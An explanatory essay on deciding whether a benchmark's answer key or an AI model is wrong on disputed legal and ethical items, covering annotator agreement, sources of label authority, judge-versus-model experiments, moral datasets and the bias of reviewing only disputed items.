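# Deciding Whether the Label or the Model Is Wrong on Legal and Ethical Questions

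## When the answer key and the model disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, called items, each with a recorded answer, called its label. The labels together make up the answer key. Researchers give the items to an AI system and report the share of its answers that match the labels as its score. Some items require free text instead of a choice between options. The key is then usually a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a person or a second AI model decides which criteria the text meets.

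Ordinary scoring assumes that the answer key is right. This assumption is much safer for arithmetic than for normative questions (questions about what the law requires, what is right or what a rule permits), because the label on a normative question is somebody's judgment. When the system's answer differs from the label, we call the item disputed. Ordinary scoring counts every disputed item as the system's error, which is sometimes a mistake.

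### Where labels come from

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks drawn from 36 bodies of data. Some of these sources were older datasets, some were collections that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released, and some were new. Most of the tasks require a yes-or-no answer.

Pictures and everyday text usually go to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Several of them label each item, and the majority answer becomes the label. Legal items more often go to people with legal training. Court decisions also serve as labels. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) points out that much of the research on predicting judgments treats the outcome of each past case as the correct answer. A label can also come from a written policy. One of the tasks that Guha and colleagues collected asks yes-or-no questions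 about judicial ethics, and the correct answers follow from the guidance of a New York State advisory committee.

Other labels are copied from existing sources. MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, became a standard way to compare language models. Students compiled it from free sources online. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked it in *Are We Done with MMLU?* and found some labels whose letter differed from the source's answer.

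If two people label the same items, the simplest measure of reliability is how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, though, because two people who answered yes or no at random would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, provide a good case to work through. Two legally trained annotators read 1,015 pairs, each made up of a passage from a French court decision and an article of the Civil Code, and judged whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Both said yes to 425 pairs and both said no to 251, so they agreed on 676, or 66.6%. The first annotator said yes to 50% of all pairs and the second to 67%. Had they handed out answers at those rates without reading anything, both would have said yes 33.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.67) and both would have said no 16.5%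 of the time (0.50 × 0.33), which makes 50% agreement by luck. Kappa is the agreement they reached beyond luck, as a share of the most they could have reached:

κ = (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.33 is low for two experts reading the same texts. But kappa does not show who is right, since two lawyers who misremember a statute in the same way will agree perfectly.

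A third expert then decided the 339 pairs on which the first two had disagreed, a step called adjudication, and chose no for 314 of them. One person therefore decided the label for a third of this key. Floro and colleagues recorded and studied these disagreements, which is unusual. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how researchers annotate legal datasets and found that all trace of disagreement had been removed from every dataset in the review, often with little explanation of how the final labels were chosen. Someone who downloads such a key cannot tell which answers were unanimous and which were decided by one person.

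### Five findings on a disputed item

A first check shows that some disputes are only grading mistakes. On one physics benchmark, the automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, although the two expressions are equal. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this case as a grader error, which it distinguishes from errors in the question or its recorded solution. Once the grading is sound, a reviewer can reach one of five findings. The items in the table are invented.

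| Finding | Item | Label | System's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | A lease requires notice in writing. The tenant telephones forty days ahead. Is the notice valid? | Yes or no: no | Yes | A telephone call is not writing. |
| The label is wrong | A buyer has 14 days to cancel, counting from the day after delivery. The goods arrive on 1 March and she cancels on 15 March. Is she in time? | No | Yes | Day one is 2 March, so 15 March is day fourteen. |
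| Both are wrong | Staff may keep gifts. They must report any gift worth over $50 and refuse any gift worth over $200. What must a clerk do with a $120 pen? | Nothing | Refuse it | The clerk may keep the pen but must report it. |
| The question is underspecified | May a person in the United States secretly record her own telephone call? | Yes | No | Some states require everyone's consent and others only one party's. The item names no state. |
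| Competent judges reasonably differ | A dying father asks his son to burn his diaries, and the son promises. His sister begs to read them. May he keep them for her? | No | Yes | People who know all the facts still weigh the promise and the sister's wish differently. |

The cancellation date and pen questions have label errors, meaning their labels are wrong by the standard the benchmark itself adopted, which is the contract's way of counting for the first and the office policy for the second. The recording question is also defective, but changing its label from yes to no would not fix it, because the question needs to name the state. The diaries question may not need fixing. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* that in many cases more than one answer is correct, and that researchers who try to fix datasets by reducing disagreement are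 oversimplifying. Telling such a case from a plain mistake requires separate tests, since a confident reviewer will tend to see mistakes where there are none.

How often each finding turns up depends a lot on the subject. Gema and colleagues had experts check 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions in every subject. In virology, 57 questions were defective, and 33 of those had a wrong label. Professional law had 18 defective questions, of which only 2 had a wrong label, 11 had more than one correct answer, and 5 had an unclear question or unclear options. In business ethics, all 14 defective questions were unclear and none had a wrong label. The law questions also tend to assume American law without stating it, a problem similar to the one with the recording question above. I would not rely on the exact counts, because 100 questions is a small sample and the team measured agreement between its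 annotators in only five subjects, none of them law or business ethics. Still, a reviewer who checked the law questions only for wrong labels would have missed most of the defects.

Photographs show a similar spread. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to flag suspect labels in ten well-known test sets, then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). On average, the workers rejected 51% of the labels they checked. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they rejected 2,916 labels, but a majority agreed with the software's proposed replacement for only 1,428. For the rest, a majority thought both the original and proposed labels fit, a majority thought neither did, or there was no majority.

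### Disputes that a recalculation can settle

In physics, a reviewer can often settle the matter by redoing the problem. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with known solutions from theoretical physicists and had AI agents attempt them. When an answer was a formula, they fixed values for the quantities in it and compared the resulting numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems, but when the researchers looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems all proved right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

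An expert can recheck a derivation, find the slip and get a number that anyone else working from the same equations would also get, so nobody had to trust the model or defer to a more senior colleague. But recalculation cannot show which convention a question's writer intended. After the final runs, the organisers discovered that two of their prompts did not fully specify the conventions to use, and they widened the key to accept the choices the agents had made.

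Some legal items can be checked this way. For example, a calendar is enough to determine the cancellation date in the table. Guha and colleagues deliberately kept to questions with objectively correct answers, and warn that their benchmark is no help on questions where "reasonable minds may differ." Much of law involves such questions, and the physicist's check isn't available for them.

A legal outcome depends partly on who decides. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and a Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which takes up a few of them, can reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień gathered 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases on the right to a fair trial. No one knows how the Grand Chamber would have ruled on the cases it never heard, and this cannot be calculated. Legal theorists disagree about such gaps. Ronald Dworkin held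 that even a hard case has a right answer that proper interpretation can find, while his opponents hold that legal rules often fail to determine one. Choosing between these views is of limited help to an evaluator with a disputed item, because even if Dworkin is right, the only way to find the answer is further interpretation, and the dispute is usually about interpretation already.

Moral items don't even have a Grand Chamber to settle disagreements. If most ethicists on a panel agree with the label, that is some evidence for it, but most of a second panel may disagree, and there is no higher body or measurement to determine which panel is right.

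The French study suggests that these hard cases make up a good part of what legal benchmarks count as model error. Floro and colleagues use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of borderline cases. Two thirds of their best system's false positives, where it found an implied citation and the label was no, fell on pairs on which the first two experts had disagreed. The experts had disagreed on 314 of the 565 pairs labeled no, so errors scattered at random would have landed on such pairs 56% of the time. The excess over that baseline is modest, though it appeared in all ten models that the team evaluated.

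### Errors in the key and errors of the model

Wrong labels did less damage when models were weak. Suppose that a key of 1,000 items contains 50 wrong labels and, for simplicity, that the model's own errors all fall on other items. A model that gets 450 items wrong will show 500 errors, a tenth of them due to the key. A later model that gets only 50 items wrong will show 100:

50 wrong labels ÷ (50 wrong labels + 50 model errors) = 50% of the measured errors

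This later model scores 90% although it is right on 95% of the items, and a flawless model could not score above 95%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that for the five most accurate vision models in one comparison, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images that reviewers or other checks had flagged as mislabeled. On a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures, the share was 31% to 37%. That is probably too low, because the judges who flagged the images missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

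The share can be higher still in physics. Ansari and colleagues had faculty and graduate researchers review apparent failures on six benchmarks. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, they traced 18 of 22 failures to a defective question or solution, 3 to the grader and 1 to the model. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very hard, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The second score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, because the reviewers excluded the rest. For these two benchmarks and two others, they checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, which biases the result in the model's favour. The size of the rise is therefore uncertain, but so many defects are hard to dismiss.

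Some of a strong model's remaining errors may be real rather than noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity, and found that the leading models of the time still failed some elementary word problems. The wrong labels had been hiding those failures. People stop looking closely at a model's errors once they expect most of them to be mistakes in the answer key.

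### The order of decisions

An evaluator who wants to act on disputed legal or ethical items has several decisions to make, and the early ones constrain the rest. The first is what the label stands for. It might record a court's holding, the reading most lawyers would give, or the text of a policy, and nobody can call it wrong until that is clear. The evaluator then chooses which items to review, who will adjudicate them, and by what procedure. Before adjudication starts, the evaluator also decides whether the adjudicators will see which answer came from the key and which from the system.

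The evaluator then has to sort the verdicts into mistakes and reasonable disagreements, and choose a scoring rule for each. Developers and other outsiders may want to contest a label, so the evaluator also has to decide who can appeal and who hears the appeal. Ideally, the evaluator writes down all these rules before any scores are known. If the answer key changes after publication, readers have to work out whether the revision corrected the benchmark or merely helped a particular model.

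## Deciding what the label stands for

Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and a benchmark item asks whether a nine-year-old may ride an electric scooter there. The label is "no" and the model answers "yes". Whether the label or the model is wrong depends on where the "no" came from. The town's court may have read the ban that way, the park keeper may have turned a scooter away, or most people in a survey may have disliked the idea. The right answer can easily differ depending on which source is used. The table lists six possible sources of authority for the label.

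| Source of authority | What "no" means | What would make the label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted law or binding precedent | The ban, as courts have read it, covers the scooter. | The key's writer missed or misread a ruling, or the law has changed since. |
| A named decision-maker | The park keeper refused. | The keeper decided something else. |
| A written policy | The park's published guidance excludes electric scooters. | The guidance has a definition or exception that lets them in. |
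| Expert consensus | Most lawyers who know this field would say no. | A fair panel of such lawyers says yes, or splits. |
| Majority opinion | Most people in the survey said no. | Someone miscounted, or the sample does not represent the town. |
| A record of how opinion divides | 62% said no and 38% said yes. | The true shares are different. |

An answer key that records a named person's decisions is easy to defend, because she can hardly be mistaken about what she decided. In some large document searches for lawsuits, for example, one designated lawyer, the Topic Authority, makes the final decision on which documents count as relevant. A reviewer who thinks she chose badly may have a reason to name somebody else, but he has not found a label error. If the label instead records how opinion is divided, a plain yes from the model cannot be wrong. The model would have to estimate the share of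 people who give each answer, and its error would be the distance between its estimates and the real shares.

Evaluators make a mistake when they collect a label on one authority and interpret it as if it rested on another. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of several judges' sentences as its answer key, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the researchers took this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately than judges. They reasoned that a system that beats the judges even on this modest standard must be closer to any plausible right answer.

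A system can come closer than individual judges to the average sentence without being better at finding the right one. Say five judges give the same burglar 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years. The average is 4, and the judges miss it by 1.2 years on average. A system that always answers 4.5 misses it by only half a year. But if the right sentence was 2 years, the system is off by 2.5 years and the judges by an average of 2. This key can measure only how well the system predicts what judges do on average.

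### Sixty-one judges and one car accident

One experiment shows how much can depend on a single reading of the law. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a realistic case file and 50 minutes to decide it. In the case, Gary Rodgers crashed a car, severely injuring his friend Beatrice Parker, who was a passenger. A court had already valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied, a routine problem that lawyers call choice of law.

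The experimenters varied three things, which made eight versions of the case. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both friends lived in the other state. The lawsuit was in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic figure, based on details in the file such as a job as a paramedic or a history as a drug dealer.

The answer key came from the law of the state where the lawsuit was filed. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a test that leaves some weighing to the judge. Its courts apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. So for a Kansas accident between two Nebraskans, the correct answer was Kansas law in Wyoming and Nebraska law in South Dakota,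 and Parker's damages were three times as high in South Dakota.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each version of the same file 25 times. GPT-5 matched the key all 200 times, while the judges had matched it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges detectably favoured the sympathetic party.

One reading is that the judges got it wrong, and their opinions contain good evidence for this. In South Dakota, 26 of the 48 judges departed from the key. Posner and Saran found that 14 of those 26 had treated the friends as living in different states because one of them moved after the accident. The South Dakota test considers where the friends lived when the accident happened, so the later move can't justify departing from the key.

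An older experiment adds to the suspicion. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had judges decide a war crimes appeal, varying the precedent and the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. Law students who decided the same case followed precedent more closely, and *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, did too.

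The other reading is that the key left out discretion that the law gives judges. South Dakota's test comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. It tells judges to consider where the injury and the careless conduct occurred as well as where the parties lived. A comment in the Restatement favours the parties' shared home state, but only as "likely to be" the one with the most significant relationship. The state's Supreme Court chose the shared home state in both of the South Dakota cases in the file, and Klerman and Spamann argue that the standard has become a rule in practice. Posner and Saran disagree. They think the materials allow departures for several reasons, including a court's opinion of which state has the better law, and they are not sure that a South Dakota judge who applied the law of the accident state was wrong.

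The judges also applied the Kansas cap less often than the key called for, in 31% of their cases instead of 46%. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's looser standard. A sense of justice would explain this. Perhaps the judges thought it unfair to take away two thirds of a badly injured woman's damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. But the sample is too small to establish the pattern, and none of the 17 South Dakota opinions that, according to the key, wrongly avoided the cap mentioned it.

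Posner and Saran print one judge's opinion as an example of discretion. The judge lists the many connections to Kansas and plays down the driver's ties to Nebraska, suggesting that he may have lived there only because he was in prison. The example is weaker than they seem to realise, because their own appendix lists the remark about prison as a factual error. According to the file, both friends had lived in Nebraska all their lives.

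How badly the judges did therefore depends on what the South Dakota label means. These scores follow from the counts that Posner and Saran report:

| Meaning of the South Dakota label | Judges who were right |
|---|---|
| The law of the shared home state is the only correct answer. | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| Either state's law is open to the judge, but a judge who departed because of a mistake about where the parties lived still erred. | 44 of 61 (72%) |
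| Either state's law is open to the judge, whatever the reasons. | 58 of 61 (95%) |

GPT-5 scores 100% on every row, but its lead over the judges shrinks from 48 points to 5 across the rows. The middle row seems the most defensible, since the South Dakota materials leave room for judgment, but a mistake about where someone lived should still count as an error. It may be a little generous, because the appendix also counts two factual errors among the 26 departures. The Wyoming labels are much safer, although two of the three judges who departed from the rule cited a public policy exception to it.

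Legal labels also need a date. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part. An item that asks about damages in Kansas without giving a year now has a wrong label, even though the label was correct when it was written.

### When the law points one way and fairness another

The car accident case doesn't show whether judges weigh fairness against law or make mistakes that happen to look fair. Katz and Zamir (2026) tested this directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, they compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice, but the models mostly did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal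 rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, but asking the models to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid.

These models have since been superseded, and the newest ones may behave differently, but the finding is still useful to anyone building a key. If the labels come from judges who balanced law and fairness, and the model is prompted to apply the law, a model that follows the prompt will disagree with the key on every item where fairness tipped the judges' decision. The evaluator will count these as legal errors, when in fact the prompt and the label apply different standards. The same mismatch can occur with contracts. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up contractual rights, or shared a loss, when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss. Whether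 that is an error depends on whether the label records what the contract entitles someone to or what decent people do about it.

Katz also proposes judging systems on discretionary questions by their consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness as well as their accuracy. This helps where no single answer is demonstrably right, but it does not settle whether following the law so strictly is good. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

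### Labels on moral questions

ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, is among the best-known sets of moral labels. It has five parts, and a label means something different in each. In the commonsense part, the label indicates whether an action is morally wrong. In the deontology part, which is about duties, it indicates whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable. In the justice part, it indicates whether someone's expectation is reasonable, and in the virtue part, whether a character shows a given trait. In the utilitarian part, it indicates which of two options is better for overall welfare, so a reader who rejects utilitarianism can still accept the label.

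Many of the longer commonsense items come from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who behaved badly. Hendrycks's team kept only posts on which nearly all the voters agreed. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues used the same forum for a dataset called Scruples but kept the split among the voters, so its labels record a division of opinion rather than a single verdict. In both datasets, the voters are whoever happens to read the forum. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) also object in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting such verdicts does not in itself demonstrate moral reasoning.

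LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that it is impossible to benchmark ethics. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers have since used its results as a benchmark for AI. For example, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with human players on nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old and people of high social status over those of low status.

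LaCroix and Luccioni first object that such data describe what people say they would do, not what anyone ought to do. If most players would rather save an executive than a homeless man, a model that treats them equally will be scored as wrong. They also argue that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, because philosophers invented them to bring out conflicts between principles. Their deepest objection concerns moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. A benchmark needs something true to compare answers with. If realism is false, ethics has no such truths, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is false. Finally, even if there are moral facts, a fixed set of items cannot cover the rare situations in which a system's mistakes might do the most harm.

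The argument works well against labels that claim to state the moral truth, but much less well against labels that only report what people prefer. "Most players preferred to spare the pedestrian" is an ordinary factual statement, and a benchmark can test whether a model predicts it. A high score then shows only that the model can predict players' views. LaCroix and Luccioni accept something close to this when they recommend talking about values instead of ethics and asking whose values they are. Few researchers have taken the advice. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models and found that most rely on a single "ground truth", even though reasonable people hold different moral views.

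### The right answer for a different reason

A model can match a label without relying on what makes it correct. When Posner and Saran tried other models on the car accident, GPT-4.1 matched the key every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming. They suspect that it always chooses the law of the state where the parties live, whatever the court's own law requires. It would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of only South Dakota cases.

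In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors drew this distinction for ethics, separating moral performance (producing morally acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that matter morally). When a model is trained on much of the internet, its training data includes most of the standard test questions and commentary on them, so it may imitate moral reasoning without stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem.

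Haas and colleagues recommend writing new questions that a model cannot have seen and changing the details one at a time. Some changes should affect the answer and some should not. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. The lie is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference. Wording and format should vary as well, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. An adjudicator can use this method on a disputed item. If the model's answer changes with the day of the week, its disagreement with the label is poor evidence that the label is wrong.

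Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the reasons people and models gave for their labels. They had three people label each of 500 ETHICS items and pick the grounds for their judgment from a list, then gave models the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the items. In one item, someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies that he stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people did so because the theft has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, while all the models classified the case as morally wrong.

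This was a pattern on items about duties and excuses. People's most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (38% of their choices), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

This result is easy to overinterpret, because people also disagreed with each other about the grounds. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of moral principles that two annotators both chose, divided by the number that either chose. On the duty items, the average overlap was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model. The grounds the models stated also may not be what produced their answers. Still, the toll-booth item shows why a key should specify whether its labels cover reasons. If the label covers only the verdict, the models were right. An evaluator who wants to test reasons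 has to collect and score them. The benchmark MoReBench does this with human-written rubrics for 1,000 moral cases, which Zhu and Lazar (2026) discuss in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*.

### Hart, Dworkin and the perspectivists

People may read an authority differently even after an evaluator has chosen it, and how an adjudicator should handle these disagreements depends partly on a theory of what they are. Hart himself used the ban on vehicles in the park to illustrate core and penumbra. A car falls in the core, while roller skates and toy cars fall in the penumbra, where a judge has to make a choice. An adjudicator who follows Hart would first decide whether the item is in the core or the penumbra. In the core, any departure from the settled meaning is an error, whether it is in the label or the model's answer. In the penumbra, the adjudicator should accept either answer or remove the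 item from the scoring. The electric scooter probably belongs in the penumbra, and so does the South Dakota standard, if Posner and Saran read it correctly.

Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 with a case that is still difficult. Some local patriots want to mount a wartime truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is not obvious that the ban applies, because a truck on a pedestal cannot run anybody over. If so, even the core cases depend on what the rule is for, and an adjudicator cannot identify them from the words alone. Experiments give Fuller some support. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that judgments about whether someone broke a rule respond to its purpose as well as its text, in people and in at least some language models. An adjudicator can still use Hart's distinction,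 but she should consider the rule's purpose before deciding that a case is easy.

Dworkin thought that even hard cases have right answers, so an adjudicator should keep looking for one in the penumbra. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and learning, who looks for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. On this view, the 48 South Dakota judges faced a question with a correct answer, and an adjudicator should not write "reasonable people differ" just because the panel is split. She should build the best argument for each side, test both against the precedents and choose one. This approach is healthy because it stops a panel from using disagreement as an excuse for not reading the cases.

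Hercules needs a political morality of his own to decide which interpretation shows the law in its best light. Two such judges, equally learned but with different convictions about compensation and personal responsibility, could reach different answers on the damages cap. Dworkin could reply that one of them must be mistaken, and perhaps one is. But the adjudicator can't tell which without relying on her own convictions, so the key will contain her moral views labeled as law.

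Perspectivism, a view about annotation rather than law, holds that datasets should keep each annotator's judgment and that models should be scored against the full range of judgments. Basile and colleagues trace disagreement to differences between annotators, features of the item and the context of the judgment, and they want evaluation to record these sources. An adjudicator who takes this view checks that the annotators understood the question and records who gave which answer, rather than choosing between the answers. This keeps minority views in the record even if someone later computes a majority.

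A perspectivist key for the South Dakota car accident cases would record that 22 judges chose the law of the shared home state and 26 chose the law of the accident state. However, 14 of the 26 had made a mistake about where the parties lived. A record of disagreement preserves such mistakes along with real differences in viewpoint unless somebody reads the reasons. For moral questions, where adjudicators have no precedents to consult, keeping the full range of answers is probably still the best of the three approaches, provided that the annotators give reasons and somebody removes the mistakes.

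### A form of words

An evaluator can make most of these choices explicit by completing a short statement for each group of items:

> According to [source], as of [date], the answer for [place or group] is [label]. A different answer is [an error / acceptable if …]. The label covers [the answer only / the answer and the reasons].

Here is how it might look for some of the cases above.

- **Wyoming:** According to the state's choice-of-law rule, as the 2017–18 case file gives it, the answer is the law of the place of the accident. A different answer is an error unless it rests on a recognised exception. The label covers the answer only.
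- **South Dakota:** According to the Restatement and the two state Supreme Court decisions in the same file, the best-supported answer is the law of the state where both parties lived. A different answer is acceptable if it weighs the listed factors and gets the facts right. The label covers the answer and the reasons.
- **An online forum post:** According to nearly everyone who voted on the post while voting was open, the writer behaved badly. A different answer is an error in predicting the vote, which may or may not be a moral error. The label covers the answer only.

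Under the South Dakota statement, the evaluator has to read opinions, which takes far more work than matching one word against another. An evaluator who lacks the resources to do that should leave those cases out of the score. If the people who built a key cannot name the source for an item, neither they nor the model's developers can say whether its label is right or wrong.

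## Choosing which items to review

Once the evaluator has written down what the labels stand for, a panel can start checking them. Expert time is expensive, so the evaluator may want to give the panel only the disputed items, where something has probably gone wrong.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions about contract law. A model matches the label on 800 of them, so its score is 80%. A panel of lawyers reviews the 200 disputed items and decides that the model was right on 90. The evaluator corrects those 90 labels and reports a new score of 89%.

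Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this procedure discrepant resolution, and they have argued about it since the 1990s. The problem is that the lawyers never saw the 800 items where the model's answer matched the label. Some of those labels may be wrong, and the model's matching answers would still be counted as correct.

### Why the score can only rise

Let *a* be the share of items that are agreed. Let *p* be the share of agreed items on which the common answer is right, and *q* the share of disputed items on which the model is right. The model's true accuracy is then

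true accuracy = ap + (1 − a)q

Discrepant resolution treats every agreed answer as right, which amounts to setting *p* to 1:

reported accuracy = a + (1 − a)q

Subtracting one from the other gives the excess:

excess = a(1 − p)

The excess cannot be negative, so if the panel judges the disputed items correctly, the reported accuracy is right or too high. The excess also doesn't depend on *q*, so a more careful review of the disputed items will not reduce it.

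The problem gets worse as models improve, because *a*, the share of labels the model matches, grows. Suppose a model matches 95% of the labels, 4% of those answers are wrong, and the panel backs the model on half of the disputed items. The evaluator would report an accuracy of 97.5%, but the true accuracy is 93.7%.

### The FDA's 220 patients

Manufacturers of diagnostic tests used to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results they had revised after rechecking only the cases where a new test and an older one disagreed. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against this practice and gives an example. A new test and an older, fallible test are each given to 220 people, and the results agree for 211 of them, or 95.9%. The other nine people are then checked with a reference standard (the best available method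 of establishing the correct answer), and the new test turns out to be right in eight cases. If the evaluator changes the older test's result in those eight cases, the apparent agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

The example also includes what the reference standard would have found for the 211 people on whom the two tests agreed. Both tests were wrong for seven of them. The new test was therefore right in 204 of the agreed cases and eight of the disputed ones, or 212 of 220 (96.4%). Counting all the agreed cases as correct overstates its accuracy by 7/220, about three percentage points.

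Among people who had the condition, the error is much larger than three points. Six of those seven people had it, and both tests missed it. On the revised figures, the new test seems to have found 45 of 46 people with the condition (98%), but it actually found 44 of 51 (86%). Comparing it with the older test before resolving any disagreements had given 40 of 44 (91%), so the correction moved this figure further from the truth. A legal benchmark could have the same problem with a rare answer. If only a few contract clauses in the set are unenforceable, and both the answer key and the model tend to mislabel them as enforceable, the model's reported success at spotting such clauses could be far too high even when its overall score is nearly right.

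The FDA notes that even settling disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Reviewing only the disputed items can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so any method raises the score unless it keeps the original label every time. On the contract law benchmark, coin flips would favor the model on about 100 of the 200 disputed items and produce a score of 90%, one point higher than the lawyers' review produced.

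Reviewing only the disputed cases can still show which test is right more often, provided that a reference standard is used to settle them. On an agreed case, both tests are right or both are wrong, so these cases cannot favour either one. But the review cannot show how much better the more accurate test is. In the nine disputed cases, the new test made one error and the older test made eight, so the new test made an eighth as many. Over all 220 people, the new test made eight errors and the older test made fifteen, so the new test made about half as many.

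By the same reasoning, the contract law evaluator can report that the answer key is more accurate than the model on these questions, since the lawyers backed the label on 110 disputed items and the model on 90. Few readers would guess that from a headline about a score rising from 80% to 89%.

An evaluator who has reviewed only the disputed items should therefore publish the original score and list the panel's verdicts separately, which is what the FDA recommends for medical tests. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows this advice. It reports the findings of further tests on specimens with conflicting results but does not revise the performance figures.

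### The quarrel over chlamydia tests

Discrepant resolution became popular because it addressed a real problem in evaluating new tests. For years, laboratories had diagnosed chlamydia by growing the bacteria from a swab, a method called culture. Culture rarely gives false positives, but it misses many infections. In the 1990s, manufacturers introduced tests that copy the bacteria's genetic material until there is enough to detect. When a new test found an infection that culture had missed, the evaluation counted this as the new test's mistake. Evaluators of strong AI models face a similar problem when their answer key is less accurate than the model.

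Most evaluators of chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests responded by retesting the disputed specimens, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2002 guidelines, *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections*. Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the agency, criticized the practice in *The Lancet* in 1996, as did other statisticians and epidemiologists. They objected that the new test's own result determined which specimens were retested. Specimens with infections that both culture and the new test had missed were never retested, so the new test seemed to detect a larger share of infections than it did.

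The choice of resolver, the method that settles the disputes, also drew criticism. Some manufacturers used an in-house test that copied genetic material in the same way as the product under evaluation but looked for a different stretch of it. Because the two tests worked in similar ways, they may have made the same errors. A second language model used to settle disputes over the first one's answers may also share its errors.

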